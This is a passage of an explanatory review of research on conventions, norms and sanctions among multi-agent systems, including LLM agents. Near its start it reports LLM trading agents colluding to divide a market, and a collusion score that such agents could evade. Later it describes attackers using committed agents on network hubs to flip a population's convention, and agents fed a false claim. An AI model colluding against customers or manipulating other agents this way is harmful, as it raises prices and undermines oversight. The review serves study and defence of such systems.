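| Governance graph | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The graph lowered the mean score for all six pairs. The written ban had mixed effects. It lowered the mean from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok-4 Fast agents but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini agents. The Controller had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the agents did not simply read the graph's rules and comply.

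### Did the fines do the work?

The models and the market were the same in all three arrangements, so the graph as a whole very probably caused the lower scores, but which part of it did so is less clear. The notices contained direct advice on how to lower the score, by diversifying across products, and updated each firm on its progress every round. The written ban gave no such feedback. Another 90 runs with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines added.

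The ban was also only one possible written rule, and it was not especially clear. It forbade firms to specialise while leaving products to competitors, but also instructed them to choose the quantities that maximised their own profit. A firm with a cost advantage in one product should specialise somewhat even when it competes, and the ban did not define how much specialisation was too much. A clearer ban, or a model that follows written rules more closely, might have produced better results.

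Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues were testing their own design. They chose its fines and credits after pilot runs, dropping settings that failed to reduce severe collusion. They then fixed the settings and collected fresh runs, which guards against reporting a lucky pilot. They compared this tuned institution with a ban given as an instruction, but they describe no similar search for the ban's best wording.

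The collusion score can also miss collusion. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of both products. The price is $70, the same as when they divide the market, and each firm earns $1,500, more than it earns by competing. But the score is 0, because neither firm specialises or dominates a product. The Oracle might still detect this, because it also checks for firms whose output barely differs. Nothing suggests that the agents did this, but because it is possible, a lower score does not prove that customers paid less. Average total profit fell from $79,829 with no governance to $66,815 under the graph, though the fines probably account for part of the fall.

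The experiment is good evidence that penalties and feedback together can work where one particular ban fails, but much weaker evidence that written rules in general do not constrain language-model agents.

### Guarantees that survive a change of agent

Severe collusion still occurred in 5.6% of runs with the graph, because a fine discourages collusion but doesn't prevent it. Software that refuses invalid actions can offer firmer guarantees about whatever it controls. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tested such guarantees in a simulated mining settlement. The settlement's institution checks every attempted action against the state of the simulated world, then either records it in a permanent ledger or refuses it with a stated reason.

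They named five properties in advance: the settlement has a single accepted history, the institution gives a reason for every refusal, agents can recover their duties from the ledger alone, the institution never accepts the same work twice, and it never accepts a false claim that an agent has completed a duty.

In one group of experiments, Marsden and colleagues kept the institution fixed and changed the agents. They disabled parts of the agents' software, shut agents down in the middle of a task, and replaced the original rule-based agents with agents running on the language model deepseek-v4-flash. All five properties held in every run. Agents that restarted with no memory of their own recovered their duties from the ledger, and the institution never accepted the same work twice.

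They also told agents about a load of ore that did not exist. Agents that accepted the claim tried to act on it roughly 900 times per run, and the institution rejected all 5,455 attempts across six runs. Agents set to distrust the source made no attempts. The ledger stayed accurate in both cases, but the agents that accepted the claim wasted a week.

How agents respond to a refusal also matters. When another agent held a resource they needed, the original agents asked for it about 40 times per run, while the language-model agents stopped after one to three requests.

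The other group of experiments changed the institution while keeping the agents the same. Saboteurs cut the supports in the mine at night, and a tribunal later had to decide why the rock face had collapsed. An examiner who already expected a face to fail did not look closely for tool marks. Marsden and colleagues compared this tribunal with one in which each warning also recorded the reading it had replaced, so that a sudden overnight change prompted a close examination. Out of 107 verdicts on sabotaged faces, those blaming an innocent agent fell from 44 to 4, and correct verdicts rose from 35 to 75.

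The tribunal's use of the agents' beliefs had more mixed effects. When there were no readable tool marks and nobody had seen the saboteurs, a tribunal that consulted those beliefs blamed innocent agents in 60 of 102 verdicts. A tribunal that did not consult them blamed nobody and left all 102 cases unexplained. In runs with eyewitnesses, a tribunal that could consult them correctly named the saboteur in 16 of 107 verdicts and never named the wrong agent on an eyewitness's word. An institution can therefore enforce its rules perfectly and still reach bad verdicts because it handles evidence badly.

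An obvious objection is that the five properties held because the designers built the institution to enforce them. Marsden and colleagues reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, and it is still worth testing whether they do so under load. This is a fair answer for invalid actions, since the institution faced thousands of them, but a weaker one for false claims of completion. Marsden and colleagues acknowledge that the language-model agents made 2,581 completion claims, all of them true, so the check was never tested on a false one.

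The three researchers built the settlement themselves, tested one language model in it, and ran most of the conditions with changed agents only three times each. No agent stood to gain by getting around the institution, so the results do not show whether the ledger would still work if a capable agent tried to falsify or bypass it.

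## How conventions arise without a designer

People who write traffic laws or auction software know in advance what the agents will have to agree on, but sometimes nobody does. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, imagine robots that have worked in a factory for five years when a batch of new parts arrives. The robots can join the parts with either of two attachments, both introduced after the robots started work. Either attachment will do, but if two robots choose different ones, fitting their parts together requires a costly conversion. The designer could not have written "use attachment A" five years earlier, but could have given the robots a general rule for learning from experience.

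### Keeping the action that has paid best

Shoham and Tennenholtz model how a convention arises as a long series of random meetings between pairs of agents. In each meeting, both agents choose an action, and each gains 1 if the actions match and loses 1 if they differ. An agent knows only its own past actions and payoffs, not whom it has met or what the rest of the population is doing.

Under the *highest cumulative reward* rule, an agent switches to another action if that action has earned it more in total over the last *m* steps than its current one. Suppose a robot uses attachment A and meets one robot with A and two with B. It gains 1 for the match and loses 1 for each mismatch, so its total for A is −1. Its total for B, which it has never tried, is 0, so it switches to B. When there are only two options, the rule amounts to copying the one the agent has met more often. A small lead therefore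 tends to grow, because the more robots use B, the more often the remaining users of A fail and switch.

If all agents follow this rule, the probability that they have reached a convention approaches 1 as the number of meetings grows, and once they reach one they never leave it. Shoham and Tennenholtz also proved that, with *n* agents, any rule based only on an agent's own history needs at least a constant times *n* log *n* meetings to guarantee agreement. This is because an agent that starts with the wrong action cannot learn that it is wrong until it meets another agent, and when meetings are random, the last few agents wait a long time for their first one.

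In simulations with 100 agents, the rule came close to this limit, and forgetting helped. When agents remembered everything, more than 85% of them agreed within 800 meetings in 3,010 of 4,000 trials. When they wiped their memories after each change of action, the number of successful trials rose to 3,298. Old payoffs reflect a population that has since changed, but an agent with too short a memory has too little information. The number of successful trials halved only when the number of options grew more than fourfold.

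The proof also covers the prisoner's dilemma, a two-agent cooperation problem. Two agents that both cheat do badly, so they eventually try cooperating. But this took so long in simulations that Shoham and Tennenholtz considered the rule useless for this game for most practical purposes. Cooperation also lasts only because agents that are all cooperating never try cheating, so they never discover that it would benefit them.

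### Learning from neighbours

Sen and Airiau (2007), in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, studied agents that learn by trial and error while constantly changing partners. An agent with one fixed partner can adapt to that partner's habits, but when partners keep changing, it is less obvious that everyone will end up doing the same thing.

In *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau placed 225 such learners on a 15-by-15 grid whose opposite edges join. The agents had to learn which side of the road to drive on. When two agents met, each received 4 if they chose the same side and lost 1 if they didn't. The researchers counted a norm as established when the average payoff reached 3.5. Agents that met only their four nearest neighbours established a norm sooner than agents that could meet anyone, probably because they met the same few partners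 more often.

This test could miss a divided population. An average payoff of 3.5 requires only 90% of meetings to match. Suppose the agents in seven rows of the grid drive on the left and those in the other eight drive on the right. Only 30 of the 450 neighbouring pairs drive on different sides, so the average payoff is about 3.67 and the grid passes. In the run that Mukherjee and colleagues illustrate, all the agents did end up on the same side, but they also report that two populations that rarely meet can settle on different sides.

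Replacing one learner with an agent that always drove on the right made no difference to the speed of agreement, but replacing four, fewer than 2% of the population, sped it up.

### The naming game

The *naming game* is a standard model of how a group comes to share a word. Each agent keeps a list of the words it knows for some object, and all the lists start empty. At each step a random speaker says a word from its list to a random listener, or invents a word if its list is empty. If the listener knows the word, both delete every other word from their lists. If not, the listener adds it.

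Here is one possible game among four agents that need a name for a container:

| Meeting | Speaker → listener | Word | A knows | B knows | C knows | D knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B | crate (new) | crate | crate | – | – |
| 2 | C → D | box (new) | crate | crate | box | box |
| 3 | A → C | crate | crate | crate | box, crate | box |
| 4 | D → B | box | crate | crate, box | box, crate | box |
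| 5 | C → B | crate | crate | crate | crate | box |
| 6 | B → D | crate | crate | crate | crate | box, crate |
| 7 | A → D | crate | crate | crate | crate | crate |

After meeting 4, three agents know "crate" and three know "box", so neither word is ahead. C then happens to say "crate". If C had said "box", B and C would both have deleted "crate", leaving A as the only agent that knew it. The group was likely to agree on a word, but which word depended on chance.

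The number of meetings needed for *N* agents to reach consensus grows roughly as *N*^(3/2), according to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026). Four times as many agents therefore need about eight times as many meetings, or twice as many per agent. The same paper identifies two ways a language model can break the rules as a listener. It may reject a word that is on its list, or it may accept a word that is not on its list and discard all the words that were.

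### Language models play the game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, later published in *Science Advances*), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play a version of this game. Each population consisted of 24 copies of one model: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each meeting, two agents simultaneously chose one of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. The prompt listed both players' choices and the payoffs from the agent's last five meetings. It described a game between two players and never mentioned a population.

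Every population agreed on a letter. Populations of three of the four models did so by round 15, while those of Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

Two further experiments used only the letters Q and M. The first compared the letters chosen by agents with empty memories to the letter that whole populations settled on. Populations favoured M. The second started with everyone agreed on one letter and added *committed agents*, which always play the other. The researchers looked for the *critical mass*, the smallest committed group that converts everyone else.

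| Model | Lone agents whose first choice was M | Runs that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

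### A bias that appears in the group

None of the four models had a statistically significant preference in its first choice, yet both Llama 3 models produced populations that chose M every time. The result for Claude is weaker, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1. After one success an agent almost always repeated its letter, and after one failure it almost always switched. At this stage the two letters were still about equally common. The difference appeared in the third meeting, among agents that had failed twice. Those that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. M therefore became slightly more common, agents that played it succeeded more often, and its lead grew.

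Calling the individual agents unbiased is therefore a little misleading. They are unbiased when they have no history, but a single agent already treats M and Q differently once it has a mixed record. An evaluator could find this without running a population, by showing one agent many possible histories. It would be hard, though, to predict from only a few such histories how large the effect on the group will be.

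In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used this approach to study larger groups. An agent that remembers five meetings, with two words to choose from, has only 1,024 possible full memories, so the researchers could record how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory. They then used these records to simulate large populations without calling the model again. They tested four models (GPT-4o, QwQ-32B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1) on eleven pairs of words from a test of social stereotypes.

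Meetings sometimes strengthened a model's initial preference and sometimes reversed it. Llama 3.1, for example, initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". Models with nearly the same starting preference could also settle on opposite words. Groups of QwQ and Phi settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. For one word pair, GPT-4o populations chose the favoured word in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and in every run at the largest. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who sees mixed results in a small group could therefore miss a bias that decides every run at full scale.

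### How few agents can overturn a convention

In experiments with people, about 25% of a group had to be committed to a new convention before the rest switched to it, and theoretical models give figures between 10% and 40%. In language-model populations the figure ranged from 2% to 67%, so some needed a committed majority. Llama 3.1 populations that started with convention Q switched to M without any committed agents.

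The figures do not rank the models reliably, because the Llama 3 populations were twice as large as the others, their agents remembered three meetings instead of five, and the researchers ran each of those tests only three times. Differences within a model are more informative. In Llama 3 populations, one committed agent could replace Q with M, but it took six to replace M with Q. The letters were equally useful, so usefulness does not explain why M was more stable.

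The critical mass also depends on where the committed agents sit in the network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents in a network where a few hubs have many more connections than the other agents. The median critical mass was 35% when the committed agents occupied the least connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 3% when they occupied the hubs. An attacker would therefore need about 300 hubs instead of 1,600 random agents. For an agent marketplace, this suggests guarding the most connected agents first, such as brokers that deal with many buyers and sellers.

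### Sparse networks

Passaro and colleagues also found that, for three of the four models, populations agreed fastest when every agent could meet every other and slowest when each had only four neighbours. In the worst case, agreement took about 12 times as long. With 16 neighbours each, no QwQ population took more than 1.8 times as long, so a modest number of connections recovers most of the speed.

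This looks like the opposite of what Mukherjee and colleagues found on their grid, but the studies used different learning rules, population sizes and networks. Passaro and colleagues also required 98% of meetings to succeed, so a divided grid that passes the 90% test would fail theirs.

Sparse connections occasionally changed the outcome too. Large GPT-4o populations always chose "she" over "he" when any two agents could meet, but with 10,000 agents and four neighbours each, they settled on "he" in 95% of runs. Such reversals occurred in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. In another case, large Llama 3.1 populations never agreed on a word when any two agents could meet, but did agree on some sparse networks. The effect depended on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly.

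These simulations reuse the 2025 study's records, so the 2026 results still describe older models. The populations also contained copies of a single model. A market with agents from several companies might behave differently, because a convention that one model favours may be a weak one for another.

### Do the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the original experiment shows conventions emerging. They object that after a successful match, the simulation's code reduces an agent's options to the matched word, which by construction makes later matches on that word more likely. They also argue that the models' training data probably includes descriptions of such games, so an agent that recognises the game may just be reproducing what the literature describes.

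To test this, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were worse at predicting the ending, though many still got it right.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that trimming is a normal part of the naming game and explains only how two agents agree. Different pairs can settle on different words, so trimming does not explain how the whole population comes to share one. They also asked the models whether they faced one opponent or a population, and all the models tested assumed a single opponent. Two players do best by sticking with their first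 successful choice, but a population in which everyone did that would stay divided.

The two-letter game supports them on this point. Suppose every agent repeats its letter after a success and switches after a failure. When a Q player meets an M player, both switch, and the population has as many Q players as before. This strategy therefore cannot explain the agreement. The agents must also be responding to longer records, as the third-meeting results suggest.

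The experiments with committed agents rule out another version of the objection, that the models were repeating a memorised ending, because such models would have kept the established letter when a minority started playing the other one. But an agent that recognised the coordination game and adapted to its partners would also have switched, so these experiments do not show that the models failed to recognise the game.

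Barrie and Törnberg have shown that recognition is likely, but not that it drives the models' choices. The reply makes it hard to believe that the models are copying a known outcome, since the result that M beats Q for Llama 3 isn't in any textbook. It leaves open whether the models learned from human writing how to react to a mixed record. That question matters a great deal to researchers who want to use the models as stand-ins for people, but less to operators of agent marketplaces, whose agents will have the same training. A bigger concern for operators is whether the result extends beyond choosing letters for points.

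### Why a stable convention can be a bad one

A population can get stuck on the worse of two conventions. Suppose two agents gain 3 each if both use a new data format, 2 each if both use the old one, and nothing if their formats differ. If a share *p* of the population uses the new format, an agent's expected gain is 3*p* with the new format and 2(1 − *p*) with the old one. The new format has the higher expected gain only when *p* is above 40%. At 30%, it has an expected gain of 0.9, compared with 1.4 for the old format, so agents that try it have good reason to switch back. An exercise from the Cultural Evolution Society makes the general point that even a more beneficial norm does poorly while it is rare.

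Some conventions treat agents unequally. If two delivery robots meet at a narrow door, the smaller may learn to always wait, because waiting delays it less than a jam would. Neither robot gains by changing its behaviour alone, even though the smaller one bears all the delay. *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations* found that learning agents develop conventions for resolving repeated conflicts, but that the payoffs determine how stable and efficient these conventions are.

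A convention may also harm people outside the interaction. Suppose selling agents come to expect every enquiry to include the shopper's home address. A shopping agent that leaves it out gets no reply, so each shopping agent has a reason to include it. The agents' success rate would be perfect, even though the shoppers would lose their privacy.

Committed agents could push a population out of a bad convention as well as a good one. In the data-format example, an operator that controlled slightly more than 40% of the agents could make the new format worthwhile for the rest. Announcing a date for everyone to switch would take less effort, but somebody would need the authority to make the announcement, and the agents would have to believe that the others would follow it.

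## How learning agents come to comply and to punish

A convention sustains itself once most agents follow it, but a norm that requires agents to give something up usually needs a penalty to enforce it. Second-order free riding can leave nobody willing to impose that penalty. In the public goods game, an agent might put its units into the pot but leave the others to fine free riders. If every agent does this, nobody is fined and free riding on contributions returns.

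### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod built a model of this problem in 1986. In his *norms game*, each of 20 agents gets a chance to defect, which gains it 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the other 19. For each chance, the computer draws a random number *S* between 0 and 1. *S* is the probability that any given agent will see the defection, and the agent knows it before deciding whether to defect. An agent that sees a defection can punish it, which takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher.

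An agent defects whenever its *boldness* is greater than *S*, and it punishes a defection it has seen with a probability equal to its *vengefulness*. Each agent keeps these two traits for life. After every four rounds, the most successful agents leave two copies of themselves, the least successful leave none and the rest leave one, with occasional random mutations.

Suppose one agent defects and one other agent punishes it. The defector ends with 3 − 9 = −6. The punisher ends with −1 − 2 = −3, and the 18 agents that did nothing end with −1 each. The defector does worst, so boldness should become rarer. But the punisher does worse than the agents that did nothing, so vengefulness should become rarer too, and once few agents punish, an agent gains by defecting.

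Axelrod ran the game five times, for 100 generations each. The runs ended in three different ways, but he concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times, for up to a million generations each. They confirmed that the norm almost always collapses.

### Punishing agents that fail to punish

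Axelrod proposed solving this with a *metanorm*, a norm about enforcing other norms. In his *metanorms game*, an agent that sees a defection and ignores it may be punished as well. Each of the 18 other agents, not counting the defector, notices this lapse with the same probability *S* and punishes it with the same vengefulness as a defection. The punished agent again loses 9 and the punisher loses 2.

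If all the others are fully vengeful, an agent that ignores a defection expects to lose 18 × 9 × *S* = 162*S*, while one that punishes it loses 2. An agent therefore loses less by punishing unless *S* is below 2/162, or a little over 1%. In all five of Axelrod's runs, the agents established the norm. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defections if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

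This result depended on when he stopped the simulation. Galan and Izquierdo also found the norm in place after 100 generations in almost every run, but it usually collapsed in the long term. When a norm works well, the few remaining defections are ones that hardly any agent can see. An agent that ignores one of them is unlikely to be caught, so it avoids the payoff loss from punishing and does better than agents that punish. Vengefulness then declines until defecting raises an agent's payoff again. Vengefulness can also drift down by chance while nobody is defecting, because it doesn't affect payoffs then.

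Oddly, this mechanism makes the norm last longer when breaking it is more tempting. Success is measured relative to other agents, so a defector that gains 3 and lowers everyone else's score by 1 is 4 ahead before any punishment. If everyone else is fully vengeful, it expects to lose 171*S*, while each of the others loses 2*S* on average by punishing it. Defecting is therefore advantageous while 4 is greater than 169*S*, or up to an *S* of about 2.4%. Many of these defections are too well hidden for punishing them to be worthwhile. If the temptation is 10 instead of 3, the limit rises to 11/169, or about 6.5%, and most defections are visible enough to keep agents punishing. In simulations with this higher temptation, the norm survived in almost all runs.

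The norm also collapsed quickly when Galan and Izquierdo divided by ten both the penalty for failing to punish and the punisher's own loss from imposing it. They consider these smaller amounts more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at those who did not complain about it. With Axelrod's original amounts, an agent could gain 3 in one round by defecting, but lose up to 171 for defecting and up to 3,078 for failing to punish. A lower mutation rate made the norm collapse sooner, as did any of three other ways of choosing which agents to copy.

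The metanorm also depends on the assumption that a single trait governs both how readily an agent punishes defectors and how readily it punishes agents that let them off. If these were separate traits, an agent could punish defectors but still free-ride by leaving others to punish the agents that don't, since punishing lowers its own payoff. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last without this link. Evolution may not provide it, but a designer of artificial agents can build in a motive to punish.

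### Learning what the group punishes

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) studies agents trained by reinforcement learning that saw only coloured images of a small simulated world. They had to learn which conduct the group punished and how to find and hit an offender, whereas Axelrod's agents already knew what a defection was and could punish it in one step.

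Agents punish with a short-range beam. A first hit freezes the target for 25 time steps. A second hit within about the next 50 steps takes 10 points from it and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. Whenever one agent is close enough to hit another, a public record stores what the first agent could see and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. The agents share this record but not their rewards or decision rules, which companies might want to keep private. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the record to a database of times drivers honked at one another.

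Each agent trains a *classifier*, a neural network that sorts situations into categories, to predict from the record whether the group would punish what the agent sees. The agent gets a bonus if it fires when the classifier puts the probability of punishment at 50% or more, and a penalty twice as large if it fires when the probability is lower. It gets neither if it holds fire. The agent also gets ordinary rewards from food and loses points when others punish it, so it can learn to enforce the norm and to obey it at the same time.

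In the first environment, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant them in another colour. Each berry is worth 1 point, except that half the agents get 2 for red and the other half get 2 for green. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is. If all 384 berry sites have the same colour, berries grow three times as fast as when the colours are equally common. To get the fastest growth, the agents have to agree on a colour (a coordination problem) and someone has to spend time planting instead of eating (a cooperation problem). An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so others can often recognise a free rider.

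The second environment, Clean Up with Startup Problem, has the same structure. Apples grow only if the agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other, and each agent would rather eat apples than clean.

In both environments, groups with the classifier and its bonus earned more in total than groups of otherwise similar learners without them, even after subtracting the penalties for being punished. They were also better at settling on one colour or one kind of pollution. They punished about as often in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from a change in whom the agents punished and when. In the berry game, switching away from the group's main colour made punishment more likely.

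Some groups settled on a bad norm of planting blue berries, which no agent preferred. Every agent gets 1 point per blue berry, whereas half the agents would get 2 points per red berry and the rest would still get 1. The agents reinforced whatever pattern of planting and punishing happened to appear early in training.

Three further tests in the cleaning game varied parts of the method. When each agent learned only from the sanctions it saw itself, the group still did better than the ordinary learners, but worse than with the public record. Making the bonus and the penalty equal, at 0.9 each, reduced the gain slightly. When the classifier kept learning throughout training, earnings rose at first and then fell. In the main experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues had stopped its training after a fixed number of steps. They are not sure why this was necessary. One possible reason is that once nobody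 breaks a norm, the classifier gets no new examples of punishment and may lose its ability to identify what the group disapproves of. Stopping its training avoids this but would also prevent it from learning a new norm.

The method removes second-order free riding by design rather than solving it, since the agents get a bonus for punishing. That is reasonable when one developer builds all the agents. But if the agents have different owners, each owner would do better by leaving the bonus out of its own agent and letting the others spend time punishing. The owners would then be the free riders, and a marketplace would need some way to make them include the bonus or pay for enforcement.

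### A pointless taboo that helped

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies how quickly agents learn to enforce and obey rules that are fixed in advance. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, collected berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and 100 time steps after eating it, an agent earned only 1 point for each further berry. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had caused the loss (a *credit assignment problem*).

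The agents could punish each other with a beam that took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. In two of the three conditions, an agent that ate a forbidden berry changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. An agent that hit a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The group still lost 20 points overall, because the target lost 35.

| Condition | Forbidden berries | Result |
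|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | Agents never learned to avoid the poison |
| Important rule | The poisonous berry | Agents learned to avoid it and earned more than with no rules |
| Silly rule | The poisonous berry and a harmless one | Agents learned to avoid the poison faster and earned the most for part of training |

The taboo on the poisonous berry helped because punishment came soon after the mistake, which made the connection between them easier to learn. The poison alone acts more slowly. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on each later berry, so it takes about 12 berries to lose as much as it would from one punishment.

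The benefit of the second taboo is more surprising, since it forbids good food and leads to extra punishments. Köster and colleagues attribute it to agents having more offenders to practise punishing early in training. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever rule the agent broke, but agents must learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. Once they punish quickly and reliably, everyone learns sooner which berries to avoid, including the poisonous one. Late in training, agents under two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents under one, although there were twice as many around.

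To check this explanation, the researchers took agents from various stages of training and put each one in an otherwise empty room with a single object. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Populations that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later. This correlation was strong with only the important rule (−0.79 across 15 populations), but weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant with the silly rule.

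The advantage in earnings was temporary. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth, but only the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. The experiment also does not explain why agents would punish, because the researchers set a large reward for it and the environment identified every offender. The researchers suggest that if agents that fail to punish were marked too, others would learn to punish them, which would be a learned version of Axelrod's metanorm, but they did not test this.

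A designer who wants agents to practise enforcement may not need a pointless rule in the live system. The agents could practise on staged violations before release, and none of them would have to give up a harmless berry. The result therefore supports training enforcement skills early more than it supports adding arbitrary rules to a marketplace.

### Cheap rules as evidence of enforcement

An earlier argument for silly rules is that they give agents information, rather than practice. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) defines a silly rule as one that gives other agents no direct material benefit when an agent follows it. Its example comes from the Awá people of Brazil, whose men use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke. Neither practice seems to make an arrow work better, but the villagers mocked the one man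 who used bright feathers. Anyone who saw this learned that the group enforces its rules, without having to wait for a serious offence.

In their model, a group contains *punishers*, who act against every violation, and others who never do. Each interaction involves a potential victim, a bystander and an outsider who breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Members do not know how many punishers the group has, but they update their estimate after each interaction. They can leave at any time for a payoff of 0.

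Silly interactions are added to the important ones, so members can learn more without taking extra risks. If 95% of interactions involve silly rules, a member sees about 20 bystanders for each important interaction, instead of one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when being a punisher doesn't reduce a member's payoff, uncertainty about enforcement stops mattering as the share of silly rules approaches 100%.

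Providing this information reduces punishers' payoffs, because they give up a small amount *c* in every interaction to show that they are willing to punish. If a share *d* of interactions are silly, a punisher gives up *c*/(1 − *d*) for each important interaction. Suppose that 80% of members are punishers. A victim of an important violation then gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and a member is the victim half the time, so each important interaction is worth 0.3 to a member. When *c* is 0.02 and there are no silly rules, punishers give up 0.02 of this. When 95% of interactions are silly, they give up 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 they gain, so they do better by leaving.

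More generally, if a share *θ* of members are punishers, a punisher gains from staying only when *c*/(1 − *d*) is less than (2*θ* − 1)/2. Silly rules can stop being worthwhile well before that limit, because a member that already has a good estimate learns little from another observation. The simulations fit this reasoning. At a cost of 0.02, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their members. As the cost fell, groups with more silly rules began to survive.

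When the rules were not too burdensome, groups with many rules coped better if members wrongly came to doubt enforcement, because members soon saw that the punishers were still there. These groups also broke up faster when there were in fact too few punishers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as an advantage, since members no longer gain from staying in such a group.

In an agent marketplace, a required format for message headers could play this role. If other agents reject badly formatted messages, a newcomer can infer that they enforce rules without first being cheated. But this inference is sound in the model only because a punisher enforces every rule. Real agents might reject a malformed header, which takes no effort, and still ignore fraud, which takes effort to investigate. Seeing the format enforced would then lead newcomers to overestimate how well other rules are enforced.

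### Victims and bystanders as enforcers

These models also differ in who punishes. In Axelrod's norms game, a defection harms every other agent, so all punishment of defectors is peer sanctioning. In the berry experiment by Köster and colleagues, the poison harms only the agent that eats it, so all correct punishment comes from third parties. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest reading their model as one with both kinds of punishment, in which victims always punish but succeed only when a bystander also punishes.

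Victims usually know that something has happened and have a motive to respond, but that motive can make their sanctions hard to interpret. In Vinitsky and colleagues' environments, an agent might fire at another because the other had broken a norm, or just to get to a berry first. A classifier trained on a record of these actions may label rivalry as disapproval. Bystanders are less likely to punish for selfish reasons, but because they also have less reason to punish at all, Köster and colleagues had to reward them for doing so.

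Third parties can make a sanction much larger. A dishonest seller loses one customer when a single shopping agent stops buying from it, but it may go out of business if a thousand others do the same. These agents need a reliable record of sellers' conduct, and a false accusation in that record would be just as damaging. Third parties can also reduce the burden on each punisher by acting together. Köster and colleagues describe a model by Boyd and others in which agents signal their willingness to punish and act only when enough others have signalled too. This can be stable because no punisher has to act alone.

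None of these experiments varied only who did the punishing, so they do not show which kind of sanction works better among learning agents.

### From trained networks to language models

The agents in these experiments from 2021 and 2022 were small neural networks that started with no knowledge of norms. Köster and colleagues' agents even had to learn that being hit by a beam is harmful. A language model's training text already covers what punishment is and which conduct people usually disapprove of, so the model should need far less practice. But this makes it harder to tell whether the model learned a norm from the group or from its training text.

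*Reading the Room* (2026) tests language models on 48 silly norms that a simulated community enforces. Some reuse instructions from an existing test, such as writing more than 400 words, but here the model isn't told the rule and has to infer it from the community's reactions. Since the models are unlikely to have met these norms in training, following them is better evidence of learning than following a familiar rule about honesty or politeness. However, a model may already have picked up the general habit of doing whatever a group rewards from human writing.

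Agents also have to learn how a group punishes. One group might expect a private warning for a late delivery, and another a public complaint. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* studies whether people who watch others punish certain violations can work out a general rule and apply it to new ones. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier could do little of this, since it only predicted whether the group would punish conduct similar to what it had already seen. A language-model agent that joins an unfamiliar marketplace would need to judge how severely the others think an offence should be punished, even if nobody there has committed it yet.

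## Designing sanctions for language-model agents

Language-model agents that are given the power to punish may not use it, or may use it against the wrong agents. The learning agents in the berry experiments punished because their designers rewarded them for it. Language-model agents usually get no such reward, so whether they punish depends on their training and instructions.

### Do language models punish free riders?

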